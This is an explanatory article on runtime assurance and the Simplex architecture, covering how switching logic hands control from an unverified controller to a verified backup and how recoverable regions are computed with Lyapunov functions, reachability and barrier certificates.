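# Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture: running an unverified controller with a verified fallback

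## What is runtime assurance?

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a way of building a control system so that it can safely use an unverified controller, one that nobody has shown to meet its safety requirements. A simpler mechanism checks the controller's behavior while it runs and overrides it before the machine becomes unsafe. Engineers use RTA in aircraft, spacecraft, cars and robots. Interest has grown with machine learning because neural networks can do control tasks that older methods cannot, but are much harder to verify. The unverified controller can also be a person. For example, one system on the F-16 fighter takes over from a pilot who is about to hit the ground.

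### The control loop

A machine under automatic control runs in a feedback loop. Sensors measure the machine's *state*, a short list of numbers, such as position, speed and heading, that determines what can happen next. The controller turns the state into a *command*, such as a brake pressure or a rudder angle. *Actuators* (brakes, motors, valves) carry out the command, the machine moves, and the sensors measure the new state. A digital controller repeats this cycle at a fixed rate, often many times a second.

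If $x$ is the state and $u$ the command, a model of the machine is a rule $x^+ = F(x, u)$ that gives the state one cycle later. The command comes from a limited set $U$ because brakes and engines have limited force, and this limit causes most of the difficulty in keeping the machine safe.

### Why not verify the controller itself?

Engineers usually test a controller, or prove things about it, before trusting it in service. Testing can take impractically long. In commercial aviation, the worst failures must be "extremely improbable", which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), puts at about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that long, and testing would have to start again after each change to the controller. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox,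 2026) raises the same objection to testing robots, and adds that failures may still occur in situations unlike any that were tested.

A proof is better in principle because it covers every input in a region at once. For neural networks, though, proofs work mainly when the network or the region is small. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verifying networks "remains an open problem". The field's annual contest includes a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs each, small enough for tools to attempt questions about whole ranges of aircraft states. For the contest's largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the tools check only whether changing some pixels of one particular picture can change the label.

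A proof about the network alone doesn't cover the machine it controls. Each command changes the machine's state, which changes the next command, and small uncertainties accumulate from cycle to cycle. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six tools that analyze this whole loop, using standard problems whose controllers have tens to hundreds of neurons per layer. None of the six could determine whether a simulated quadrotor drone, whose controller has only three hidden layers of 64 neurons, reaches its target altitude within five seconds. Their own tool did best overall. They also tested it on an emergency braking system that works from camera images, for which earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. The new tool reduced that to 2,752, which is real progress, but more than a quarter of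 the cells remain undecided even though the car only has to brake in a straight line.

The large models that now control some robots from images and spoken instructions are far beyond this range. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out another problem: safety requirements concern objects, distances and movement, whereas a vision network works on pixels. To prove that such a network is safe, someone must first define "safe" in terms of its inputs, and often nobody knows how.

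### Three parts, and one turn of the loop

Runtime assurance lets a system run a capable controller without proving that controller safe. The safety proof instead covers parts of the system that are easier to verify. Its classic form, the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, has three parts.

| Part | Job | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Does the task well; nobody has verified it | advanced, complex, high-performance, nominal or unverified controller |
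| Backup controller | Keeps the machine safe; simple enough to verify | baseline, safety, recovery, reversionary, fallback or high-assurance controller |
| Switching logic | Decides at each cycle whose command reaches the actuators | decision module, decision logic, safety monitor and switch |

The names vary because people in several fields have reinvented the idea independently. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses "advanced" and "baseline" for the two controllers. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) uses "advanced" and "reversionary", and the University of Illinois lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* use "high-performance" and "high-assurance" for the two subsystems. "Baseline" is ambiguous, because Mehmood and colleagues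 use it for the backup, but Hobbs and colleagues also list it among the names that other authors give the primary.

To see the parts at work, suppose a car is heading straight for a wall at 100 miles per hour, or 44.7 meters per second. Its control loop runs ten times a second. Its brakes can take 8 meters per second off the speed every second, so it needs about 125 meters to stop. The primary controller is a neural network, and the backup controller does one thing, which is to brake as hard as possible. One cycle goes like this:

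1. The sensors report that the wall is 130 meters away and the speed is 44.7 meters per second.
2. The primary controller computes its command: hold this speed. The backup controller, running alongside, computes full braking.
3. The switching logic works out where the primary's command would leave the car at the next cycle. The answer is 125.5 meters from the wall, where the backup could still just stop it.
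4. The switching logic therefore sends the primary's command to the actuators, and the car holds its speed.

A tenth of a second later the sensors report 125.5 meters, and the primary controller again computes "hold this speed". That would leave the car 121 meters from the wall, which is too close to stop. This time the switching logic sends the backup's command instead, and the car comes to rest about 60 centimeters short of the wall. (A real design would add a margin for sensor error, slow brakes and wet roads.)

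If $u_{des}$ is the primary's command, $u_b$ the backup's and $u_{act}$ the one that reaches the actuators, the rule is:

- $u_{act} = u_{des}$ if the backup could still save the machine from the state that $u_{des}$ leads to;
- $u_{act} = u_b$ otherwise.

Some newer designs replace the outright switch with a *safety filter*, which passes on the primary's command if it is safe and otherwise changes it only as much as needed to make it safe. In the car, a filter would begin by braking gently. Both designs depend on knowing the states from which the machine can still be kept safe.

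### Safe now and safe from now on

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it is not yet breaking any safety rule. It will reach the wall in about 14 thousandths of a second, probably before a control loop running ten times a second completes another cycle. Stopping in two feet would take a deceleration of more than 160 times gravity, so no controller can prevent the crash.

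The example separates two sets of states that are easy to confuse. The *constraint set* contains the states in which no safety rule is being broken at this moment. Engineers write each rule as a function that must not go below zero:

$$C = \{x : g_i(x) \ge 0 \ \text{for}\ i = 1, \dots, M\}$$

The car has one rule, and $g(x)$ is its distance to the wall. For two aircraft that must stay at least 30 meters apart, $g(x)$ is the distance between them minus 30.

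The *recoverable region* contains the states from which a given backup controller can keep the system within the constraint set from now on. Let $x_b(t)$ be the state at time $t$ if the system starts at $x$ and the backup is in control throughout. Then

$$R = \{x : x_b(t) \in C \ \text{for all}\ t \ge 0\}.$$

The car two feet from the wall is in $C$ but outside $R$. A monitor that triggered only when a rule was broken would act too late, so the switching logic has to switch to the fallback before the car leaves $R$.

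The recoverable region $R$ depends on the backup controller. With brakes half as strong, the car in the worked example would need 250 meters to stop, so $R$ would shrink. If the backup could also steer, $R$ might grow, because a car 100 meters from the wall can no longer stop but may still be able to swerve. A state outside $R$ is one that this backup cannot save, though a different backup might.

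Two more kinds of set come up whenever engineers try to find $R$. An *invariant set* is one that the system never leaves once inside, under a given controller:

$$x(0) \in S \ \Rightarrow\ x(t) \in S \ \text{for all}\ t \ge 0.$$

The simplest example is a parked car with the brakes on, which stays at rest. The constraint set is usually not invariant, as the car near the wall shows, but the recoverable region is invariant under its backup controller by construction. If the backup can keep the car safe from now on, it can still do so a second later, provided it has stayed in control.

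The *reachable set* contains all the states the system could be in after a given time. If the system starts somewhere in a set $A$, and $w$ stands for disturbances such as wind, which stay within known limits $W$, then

$$\mathrm{Reach}(t, A) = \{x(t) : x(0) \in A,\ u(s) \in U,\ w(s) \in W \ \text{for}\ 0 \le s \le t\}.$$

If the car traveling at 44.7 meters per second can brake at up to 8 meters per second squared or accelerate at up to 3, then one cycle later its speed must be between 43.9 and 45.0 meters per second, and it must be between 4.43 and 4.49 meters closer to the wall, whatever the primary controller does. If every one of those states is recoverable, the switching logic can let any command through for that cycle without examining it. Hobbs and colleagues also use the term more narrowly, fixing the command to the backup's and letting only the disturbance vary, which gives the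 states a recovery could pass through under disturbances such as wind.

For a car approaching a wall, $R$ follows from the stopping-distance formula, but computing it for an aircraft near mountains is the hardest part of the design.

### What the arrangement promises

Suppose the machine starts inside the recoverable region. At each cycle, either the primary's command keeps it there and the switching logic lets the command through, or the backup takes over and keeps it there. So the machine never leaves the region, and since the region lies within the constraint set, the machine never breaks a safety rule.

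That argument does not depend on how the primary controller works. The primary could be a neural network, a beginner's program or a pilot. Engineers therefore have to verify only the switching logic, the backup and the model of the machine that both rely on, and they can retrain or replace the primary without repeating that work. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this *separation* in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. They see it as the main attraction of runtime assurance for learned controllers, which change too often for anyone to certify the full loop each time. They also prove that separation holds only under certain conditions, including that the primary can reach the actuators only through the switching logic.

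Slagel, White and colleagues, most of them at NASA's Langley Research Center, have checked the argument with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Their proof covers a general Simplex system and assumes nothing about how the primary controller works internally. Their analysis also gives a requirement for how often the sensors must take readings, because switching logic that checks too rarely may switch too late for the backup to keep the system safe.

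Runtime assurance keeps the machine safe but doesn't make the primary controller perform better. A poor primary will repeatedly reach the edge of the recoverable region, so the machine will spend much of its time under the backup's control, where it is safe but not very useful. Hobbs and colleagues warn against treating runtime assurance as a substitute for having some confidence in the primary. Runtime assurance also adds cost, more parts that can fail and more openings for an attacker. They advise leaving it out where a simple controller can do the job, or where engineers can test or verify the primary exhaustively.

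### Warnings and spare copies

Many machines already carry monitors that raise an alarm, but an alarm needs somebody to respond to it. In runtime assurance, the mechanism that detects the danger also has authority over the controls. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when an F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered a recovery over the radio three times. These warnings were correct but had no effect because the pilot was unconscious. The automatic system saved the pilot by rolling the wings level and pulling up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

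Spare copies of a controller protect against hardware failures, such as a broken wire or a burnt-out chip, because two identical computers are unlikely to break at once. They do not protect against a design mistake, because every copy contains it. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two navigation units with the same hardware and software, one active and one on standby. On its first flight, in 1996, the standby unit failed after about 37 seconds, and the active unit failed less than a tenth of a second later for the same reason, according to BTW Media's account of the official inquiry. In digital controls for nuclear plants, software faults shared by identical copies are the main concern when several channels fail together, and the established defense is to use different designs, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering.

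Two copies of one neural network share their mistakes in this way, since they compute the same wrong command from the same camera image. The backup controller in a runtime assurance system has a different, simpler design and does a smaller job. It can stop the car but cannot drive it to its destination. A standby computer usually takes over when the active one breaks down, but the switching logic in the car took control because of where the car was about to be, while the network was still running exactly as built.

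## Where did the Simplex architecture come from?

The Simplex architecture came out of Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s, mainly from its Software Engineering Institute, a research center funded by the US Department of Defense. Its designers wanted a way to replace the control software of a running factory or defense system without letting a faulty new version do harm.

### Software that nobody dared to change

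*Real-Time Fault Tolerant Computer Systems* (Lehoczky, Sha and colleagues, 1993), a yearly report to the US Office of Naval Research, already described the Simplex architecture by name. The researchers tried it on a ball rolling along a beam. The switching logic was very sensitive to noise, because errors in the ball's measured velocity strongly affected whether the ball still seemed recoverable. They added an observer, a program that estimates quantities such as velocity from noisy measurements, and the system could then operate over a much larger range of states.

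*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) illustrates the industrial problem with the story of a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality and demonstrated it in a pilot plant. The change needed only minor edits to the control program. But the technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to edit it had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager persuaded management to drop the idea.

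Critical systems often ran the same software on several computers and used the majority's output, but this redundancy did not help engineers upgrade the software safely. Sha and colleagues call the problem the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the two old ones outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the good one.

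Their solution was *analytic redundancy*. Two components are analytically redundant if both meet the same requirements, even when their outputs differ. An oxygen mask and a pressurized cabin work differently, but both keep passengers alive. Similarly, a new controller may send commands that the old one never would, as long as the machine stays within agreed limits. The computers therefore monitor the machine's behavior instead of comparing outputs.

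### Containing wrong commands and late ones

In the 1995 design, ordinary control programs can communicate only with one another and with a trusted *safety unit*, which handles all traffic with the rest of the system. If a new program misbehaves, the safety unit can lock it in a safe state. Each subsystem normally runs in its own area of memory, so a bug in one cannot corrupt another.

Timing needs separate protection. A program stuck in an endless loop can keep the backup from running by using up the processor's time, even if it sends no wrong command. Sha and colleagues offer two defenses. The operating system can measure the processor time each program uses and compare it with the expected amount, which adds some overhead. Alternatively, the safety unit can have higher priority than the programs it guards. If it needs 2 milliseconds in every 20, it gets them on time, and a runaway program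 can waste only the other 18. Engineers can use scheduling theory to check beforehand that every task will meet its deadline.

An upgrade then goes in stages:

1. The system starts the new program alongside the old one.
2. The new program receives live data and computes commands, which the system monitors but does not use.
3. The system waits for those commands to settle.
4. It turns the old program's output off and the new one's on.

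The team built two prototypes. In one, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless constantly corrected. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bug they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve control but not worsen it. The other prototype used three computers, with one in control and the others monitoring it. If a majority detected a rule violation by the leader, they replaced it within two sampling periods of the slowest computer. A single upgraded machine could therefore lead and improve control, which removes the paradox, and even an attacker with full administrator rights on one machine could not degrade control. Letting strangers insert bugs tests the software hard, but a pendulum is easy to protect because its physics is simple and well known.

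In *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) demonstrated the design on plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard chipmaking step that uses an electrically charged gas to lay thin films on wafers. This widened the case for Simplex, since a bad upgrade in a chip plant may be very expensive even if it hurts nobody. The same four authors worked out the switching method in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998). Their method detects faults from how the physical system's state changes over time, so it doesn't need to inspect the faulty program. From this they derived the rule that picks a controller in each sampling period.

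Both papers assume that the machine itself is intact. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha later pointed out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine responds to commands, and that the original design may then stop working.

### The 2001 argument about reliability

By 2001 Sha had moved to the University of Illinois. His article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. The University of Illinois slides describe two camps. One holds that engineers should build several versions of a program, because different versions are unlikely to share a mistake. The other would spend the whole budget on making one version as reliable as possible.

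Sha started from three observations: complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A simple formula fits the first two:

$$R = e^{-kCt/E}$$

$R$ is the probability that the software runs for time $t$ without failing. $C$ is its logical complexity, roughly the number of cases someone would have to check to verify the software. $E$ is the development effort and $k$ is a constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

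The third observation implies that dividing effort among diverse versions makes each one less reliable. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote. With three teams, each gets a third of the effort, so each version's failure rate triples and its reliability falls from $R$ to $R^3$. If the versions fail independently, at least two of the three work with probability $3R^6 - 2R^9$.

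Another option is the *recovery block*, in which each result is tested before use and the next version takes over if the result fails the test. The table shows the formula's results for both options and for a complex program with a simple backup, assuming that one team with the whole budget would reach a reliability of 0.90 and that failures are independent.

| How the team spends the budget | Reliability |
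|---|---|
| One complex version | 0.90 |
| Three complex versions, majority vote | 0.82 |
| Three complex versions, perfect test of each result | 0.98 |
| One complex version and a backup a tenth as complex, half the budget each, perfect test | 0.996 |

The simple backup does best. Even if the complex version always failed, the backup alone would still give 0.98, so independence matters much less here than it does for voting.

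The comparison favors Simplex in two ways, however. First, it assumes a perfect test, and the formula leaves out the effort of building one. The third row shows that this test produces most of the gain, even with no simple component. Foo's slide summary of the article reports that Sha himself called both the perfect test and the independent faults hard to achieve in practice. Second, the simple backup does a smaller job. Its 0.996 is the chance of meeting the critical requirements, whereas the three voting versions all try to meet every requirement.

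### Does diversity really lose?

According to Foo's summary, a single version beats three voting ones "nearly all the time". That holds over most of the reliability scale, but above about 0.956 the same formula favors voting. If one team could reach 0.99, three teams splitting the same budget would reach 0.997 by voting. Critical systems need reliabilities in this range, so for them the case against voting depends on whether the versions fail independently.

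Software versions written by separate teams may well not fail independently, since a case that one team finds difficult is likely to trouble the others too. At high reliabilities, voting among the versions loses its advantage once they have about a third of their failures in common. According to Foo, Sha objects that nobody can ensure independence or reliably measure the effect of its absence.

Supporters of diversity have a good reply. The Centre for Software Reliability in London traces interest in it to the severe difficulty of making any single version very reliable by testing and debugging, and Sha makes the same observation about the last few bugs. In the formula, the failure rate falls in proportion to effort. If the last bugs are harder to remove than that, one team with triple the budget gains less than the formula predicts. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, also "highly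 recommends" diverse design at its highest integrity level, according to Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*.

Simplex is itself a form of diversity, but its advantage comes from separating essential requirements from desirable ones. Sha illustrates this in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with sorting, where correct order is essential and speed is only desirable. A fast, unverified program sorts the list. A small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

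A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the backup could still save the machine after the command is carried out. For Simplex, the perfect test in the table requires finding the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can save the machine. Sha approximated this region with an ellipsoid.

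The argument also counts verified software as adding no complexity if engineers can reuse it unchanged. But a backup with a long record on one machine still needs to be checked on the next. Gluch and Weinstock (1997), in *Workshop on the State of the Practice in Dependably Upgrading Critical Systems*, note that the Ariane 5 rocket's software came partly from the Ariane 4 and could not handle the new rocket's higher velocities.

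### The Boeing 777

Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. According to Sha, its software has a sophisticated normal controller written for the 777 and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft "should fly within the stability envelope" of the secondary one.

*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a description from inside Boeing, supports only part of this. It lists three modes. In Normal mode, the flight computers run the full control laws, including protections that make the controls heavier as the pilot nears a limit, such as the limit on bank angle. In Secondary mode, the same computers run a reduced set without those protections. Direct mode bypasses the computers and sends the pilot's inputs to the electronics that move the control surfaces.

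The 777 is evidence that an airliner can carry simpler modes as a fallback, but it is a poor example of Simplex switching. It drops to its Secondary mode when enough equipment has failed, for example when it loses all its air data. Bartley describes no monitor that checks whether the secondary mode could still recover the aircraft, so nothing in that account would trigger the switch if a design error in the normal laws flew a fully working aircraft toward danger. Bartley also does not trace the secondary laws to the 747. Bartley likens the 777's cockpit controls to those of the 747-400, but that aircraft's primary controls are mechanical.

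### From upgrades to learned controllers

The idea of using Simplex for learned controllers is nearly as old as Simplex. By 1993, Lehoczky and colleagues had built a primary controller using fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, and planned another using a neural network. They saw Simplex as a way to use methods whose behavior nobody could predict over the full range of conditions. But upgrades remained the main concern for years. Sha's *Upgrading real-time control software in the field* (2003) was still about new software versions, and by then also about attacks that might arrive with them.

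When Simplex protects an upgrade to a conventional program, the protection can be temporary because engineers can find and fix the bugs. Sha and colleagues expected in 1995 that engineers would relax some of the runtime checks as the risk from a new component fell. The old version is also an obvious backup, since it has already run the plant for years. A neural network may need a monitor for as long as it is in service, because it has no faulty line to correct and retraining it to fix one mistake may introduce others. There may also be no older controller that can do the job, in which case engineers have to design a backup and prove that it works. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues include formal verification of the backup in their definition of Simplex.

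The 2001 formula is also harder to apply to a learned primary, because it is unclear how to count a network's complexity or how much reliability another month of training would add. This barely weakens the safety argument, which depends on knowing the machine's state and not on a reliability figure for the primary. The 1995 design assumed that the controllers could observe that state. A pendulum's angle is easy to measure, but a car's position among other cars may have to come from camera images. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory fleet of small cars that sometimes collided and whose vision system had flaws. A redesign using Simplex reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported its confidence in each location, so that the system could stop any car whose position was too uncertain.

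## How is the point of switching computed?

The switching logic has to act before the machine leaves the recoverable region, but it runs only once per cycle. It therefore has to predict one cycle ahead and switch if the machine could leave that region before the next check.

### The switching rule and its proof

Let $x_k$ be the state at the $k$-th decision and $\Delta$ the time until the next one. Let $\mathrm{Reach}_{\le\Delta}(x_k)$ be the set of all states that the machine could pass through in that time with the primary in control, whatever the disturbances. If $R$ is the recoverable region, the rule is:

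- the primary's command goes through if $\mathrm{Reach}_{\le\Delta}(x_k) \subseteq R$;
- otherwise the backup takes over at once.

This keeps the machine within its constraint set $C$ if five assumptions hold:

1. The machine starts in $R$.
2. At each decision the logic knows the state, or a set of states that certainly contains it.
3. The predicted set contains every state that the machine can really reach. The model must therefore be right, and disturbances must stay within their assumed limits.
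4. From every state in $R$, the backup really does keep the machine in $C$ from then on, under the same disturbances.
5. The logic finishes on time, its choice takes effect immediately, and the hardware works.

The proof is by induction. Assumption 1 puts the machine in $R$ at the first decision. Suppose it is in $R$ at some decision. If the check succeeds, every state up to and including the next decision lies in $R$, and so in $C$. If the check fails, the backup takes over from a state in $R$. The machine then stays in $C$ by assumption 4, and in $R$ because $R$ is invariant under the backup. Either way, the machine is in $R$ at the next decision, which completes the induction.

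Yang, Islam and colleagues give a slightly more permissive rule in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. States between decisions need only be safe, because the backup cannot take over then, but every state possible at the next decision must be recoverable. They also assume that the switching logic has access to the primary's command and that this command stays constant until the next decision. If the logic does not have access to the command, it must allow for the worst possible command.

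### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 20 meters per second. Its backup brakes at 5 meters per second squared, the primary can accelerate at up to 3, and the logic decides every 0.1 seconds. With speed $v$ and braking $b$, the stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ meters.}$$

Switching at 40 meters would be safe only if the logic could act at that exact instant. In the worst case the primary accelerates fully until the next decision. The car then travels 2.0 meters and reaches 20.3 meters per second, from which it needs 41.2 meters to stop. With $a$ for the worst-case acceleration and $d$ for the distance to the wall, the primary may keep control only if

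$$d \ \ge\ v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2 + \frac{(v + a\Delta)^2}{2b} \approx 43.2 \text{ meters.}$$

If the car is 43.3 meters from the wall at a decision, the check succeeds. If the primary then accelerates fully, the car will be just under 41.3 meters from the wall at the next decision and will need 41.2 meters to stop. The backup therefore brakes, and the car stops about 8 centimeters from the wall. If the primary only holds its speed until the backup brakes, the car stops 1.3 meters from the wall.

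The distance at which the car must switch depends heavily on how often the logic decides:

| Time between decisions | Command unknown, worst case assumed | Command known to be "hold speed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 40.3 m | 40.2 m |
| 0.1 s | 43.2 m | 42.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 56.6 m | 50.0 m |
| 1 s | 74.4 m | 60.0 m |

This calculation is short because the backup's path has a simple formula. A few other machines are as convenient. Hobbs and colleagues work out the case of a vehicle that moves at a constant speed of 1 beside a wall and cannot stop, rather like a small airplane. Its backup always turns the same way, in a circle of radius 1. If $x_1$ is the distance to the wall and $\theta$ the heading, the recoverable region is

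$$x_1 \ge 1 + \sin\theta.$$

A vehicle heading straight at the wall needs one turning radius of room. A vehicle moving parallel to the wall needs two radii if the backup's turn takes it toward the wall, and none if the turn takes it away.

Most machines have no such formula, so engineers compute an approximation of $R$. The approximation must lie inside the true region, because counting even one unrecoverable state as recoverable breaks the proof. Leaving out recoverable states is safe, but the logic will take control from the primary unnecessarily in those states. Engineers use four main methods, which differ in the machines they can handle and in how many recoverable states they leave out.

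### Ellipsoids from a Lyapunov function

The original Simplex designs used a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction. Its value only falls while the backup is in control, so if it starts below a given level, it stays below that level. The states below that level therefore form an invariant set.

The method needs a linear model, $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state changes and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. It also needs a linear backup, $u = Kx$. The design then goes as follows:

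1. Take $V(x) = x^{T}Px$ as the Lyapunov function, with $P$ a matrix still to be found. The states with $V(x) \le 1$ form an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in any number of dimensions.
2. Require $V$ to fall along every path. This holds if $(A+BK)^{T}P + P(A+BK)$ is negative definite, meaning that $x^{T}Mx < 0$ for this matrix $M$ and every nonzero $x$.
3. Write each safety rule and each actuator limit as $c_i^{T}x \le 1$, and require the ellipsoid to fit inside it. This holds if $c_i^{T}P^{-1}c_i \le 1$.
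4. Among all the ellipsoids that qualify, choose the one with the largest volume.

A change of variables turns these requirements into *linear matrix inequalities*, a type of constraint that standard software solves quickly. The software can design the backup and its region together by solving for both $K$ and $P$. While the machine runs, checking whether a state lies inside the region takes only a few multiplications.

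Hobbs and colleagues give a small example. A mass must keep both its position $x_1$ and its velocity $x_2$ between $-1$ and $1$, and its backup acts like a spring with a damper, so that $\dot{x}_1 = x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = -x_1 - x_2$. They use

$$V(x) = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2.$$

The rate of change of $V$ is $-0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$, which is negative everywhere except at rest in the center. The ellipse $V \le 1$ fits inside the square of allowed states and covers about 69% of it. But the ellipse excludes some states from which the backup would bring the mass to rest without breaking either limit. For example, when the mass is at position 0.9 and moving back toward the center at 0.9, $V$ is 1.7, well outside the ellipse.

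Some of this loss comes from the ellipsoid's shape, and it gets worse with more state variables. In slides titled *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) compare a ball with the smallest box that encloses it. The ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but only about 0.25% in ten. Real recoverable regions aren't boxes, so these figures only illustrate how much an ellipsoid can miss.

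Bak and colleagues give two more reasons the method is too cautious. The ellipsoid leaves out every state in which the backup would push an actuator to its limit, although a backup at full force may still recover the machine. Engineers who do all the computation in advance must also add a buffer inside the ellipsoid, wide enough for the worst command the primary could send in one cycle. The method also assumes a linear model, so engineers must first approximate a nonlinear machine by a linear one, and that approximation is usually accurate only near one operating point.

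### Reachable sets computed in advance

A direct way to find the recoverable region of a nonlinear machine is to simulate the backup from many starting states and record which ones it recovers from, but the number of simulations quickly becomes too large to run. Bak and colleagues consider a machine with 11 state variables, each divided into 100 steps. That gives $10^{22}$ starting states, which would take 317 million years to simulate at a millionth of a second each. A year of computing would allow only about 17 steps per variable, or one every 20 degrees for an angle. The simulations also would not prove that the backup can recover from states between the grid points.

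Offline reachability closes those gaps by following whole sets of states at once:

1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. For each cell $A$, compute $\mathrm{Reach}_b(t, A)$, the set of states that the machine could be in after time $t$ with the backup in control, under all disturbances. Wherever the exact set is too complicated, use a simpler and larger one.
3. Mark the cell recoverable if this set stays within $C$ up to some time $H$, and at $H$ lies entirely in a set already known to be safe for good, such as all the states in which a car is parked.
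4. Repeat the calculation for one cycle with the primary in control and any command allowed. Wherever the machine could leave the recoverable cells, the logic must switch.

The result is a lookup table for the switching logic. The method handles nonlinear machines and *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, such as a pump turning on or off. But Yang and colleagues point out that the number of regions to explore tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Engineers may also need long experience with a tool to set its parameters well.

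Storing the reachable sets can be a problem too. Bak and colleagues cite an example in which the tool Flow\* used about 300 kilobytes per time step to describe the reachable sets of a biological model with nine variables. The example's ten steps together covered only a hundredth of a time unit.

The method becomes too cautious when the enlargements in step 2 accumulate, since each set is the starting point for the next. Bak and Johnson give an example in a paper reprinted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018). A simple controller brings a point moving along a line to position 1 by adjusting the point's acceleration 200 times a second. In simulation the point settles there easily, but two leading tools, Flow\* and SpaceEx, produced sets that kept growing because each controller update added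 a little error. Bak and Johnson remedied this by modeling the controller as acting continuously, with an extra uncertainty large enough to cover the effect of the updates.

A backup controller also runs in cycles, and a recovery may take hundreds of them. If the computed sets grow like this, step 3 never succeeds and the table lists recoverable states as lost.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* avoids following the machine's path at all. It is a function $B$ whose zero level separates the safe paths from the unsafe states. If the machine under its backup obeys $\dot{x} = f(x, w)$, where $w$ is the disturbance, then $B$ must satisfy three conditions:

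- $B(x) > 0$ at every unsafe state;
- $B(x) \le 0$ at every starting state;
- $\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x, w) \le 0$ for every state and disturbance, which means that $B$ never increases as the machine moves.

A machine that starts with $B \le 0$ can then never reach a state where $B > 0$, so the backup can recover it from any state with $B \le 0$. Machines with several modes need a further condition, that a change of mode cannot take $B$ from below zero to above it. Strictly, $B$ only has to stop increasing at the boundary $B = 0$. The stronger condition makes the search much easier but rules out some functions that would have worked. (*Control barrier functions*, which safety filters use, apply a similar idea to the choice of command.)

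Yang and colleagues find $B$ in three steps:

1. They take a polynomial with unknown coefficients.
2. They restate each condition so that some expression has to be a sum of squares, which can never be negative. Suppose, for example, that the unsafe states are those with $g(x) \ge 0$. If $B(x) - \varepsilon - \sigma(x)g(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are both sums of squares, for some small positive $\varepsilon$, then $B$ is at least $\varepsilon$ at every unsafe state. An optimization program searches for coefficients that make this work.
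3. They pass the answer to Z3, a program that checks logical and arithmetic statements. This step is needed because the optimizer works with rounded numbers and sometimes returns a wrong solution.

A test of this method used a water tank whose level must stay between 0 and 11. The recoverable region ran from 0.0384 to 10.9709, over 99% of the allowed range. If the primary is filling the tank at 4 units per second and the next decision is half a second away, the level will rise by 2 before then, so the backup must take over once the level is above 8.97.

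The result was less precise for a car that must stop at a stop sign. The sign stood at position 11.3, but the search succeeded only with the sign modeled at least 1.3 closer. This car would therefore hand over control earlier than necessary. Finding and checking the certificates took less than two seconds in each case.

These problems are small, with one and two continuous variables and no disturbances, and Yang and colleagues had to adjust both models to suit the software. Other engineers have used sums of squares on a life-support system with ten state variables, so the approach can handle larger problems. It works best when polynomials describe the machine. A failed search is hard to interpret, because a certificate may exist that the chosen type of polynomial cannot express.

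Yang and colleagues still use reachability to predict what the primary controller could do before the next decision. The reachable sets hardly grow over such a short time, so this takes far less computation than following a whole recovery.

### Reachable sets computed during operation

The methods so far try to describe the whole recoverable region before the machine is switched on. But at each decision, the switching logic only has to check whether the next few states are recoverable, and it can do that while the machine is running.

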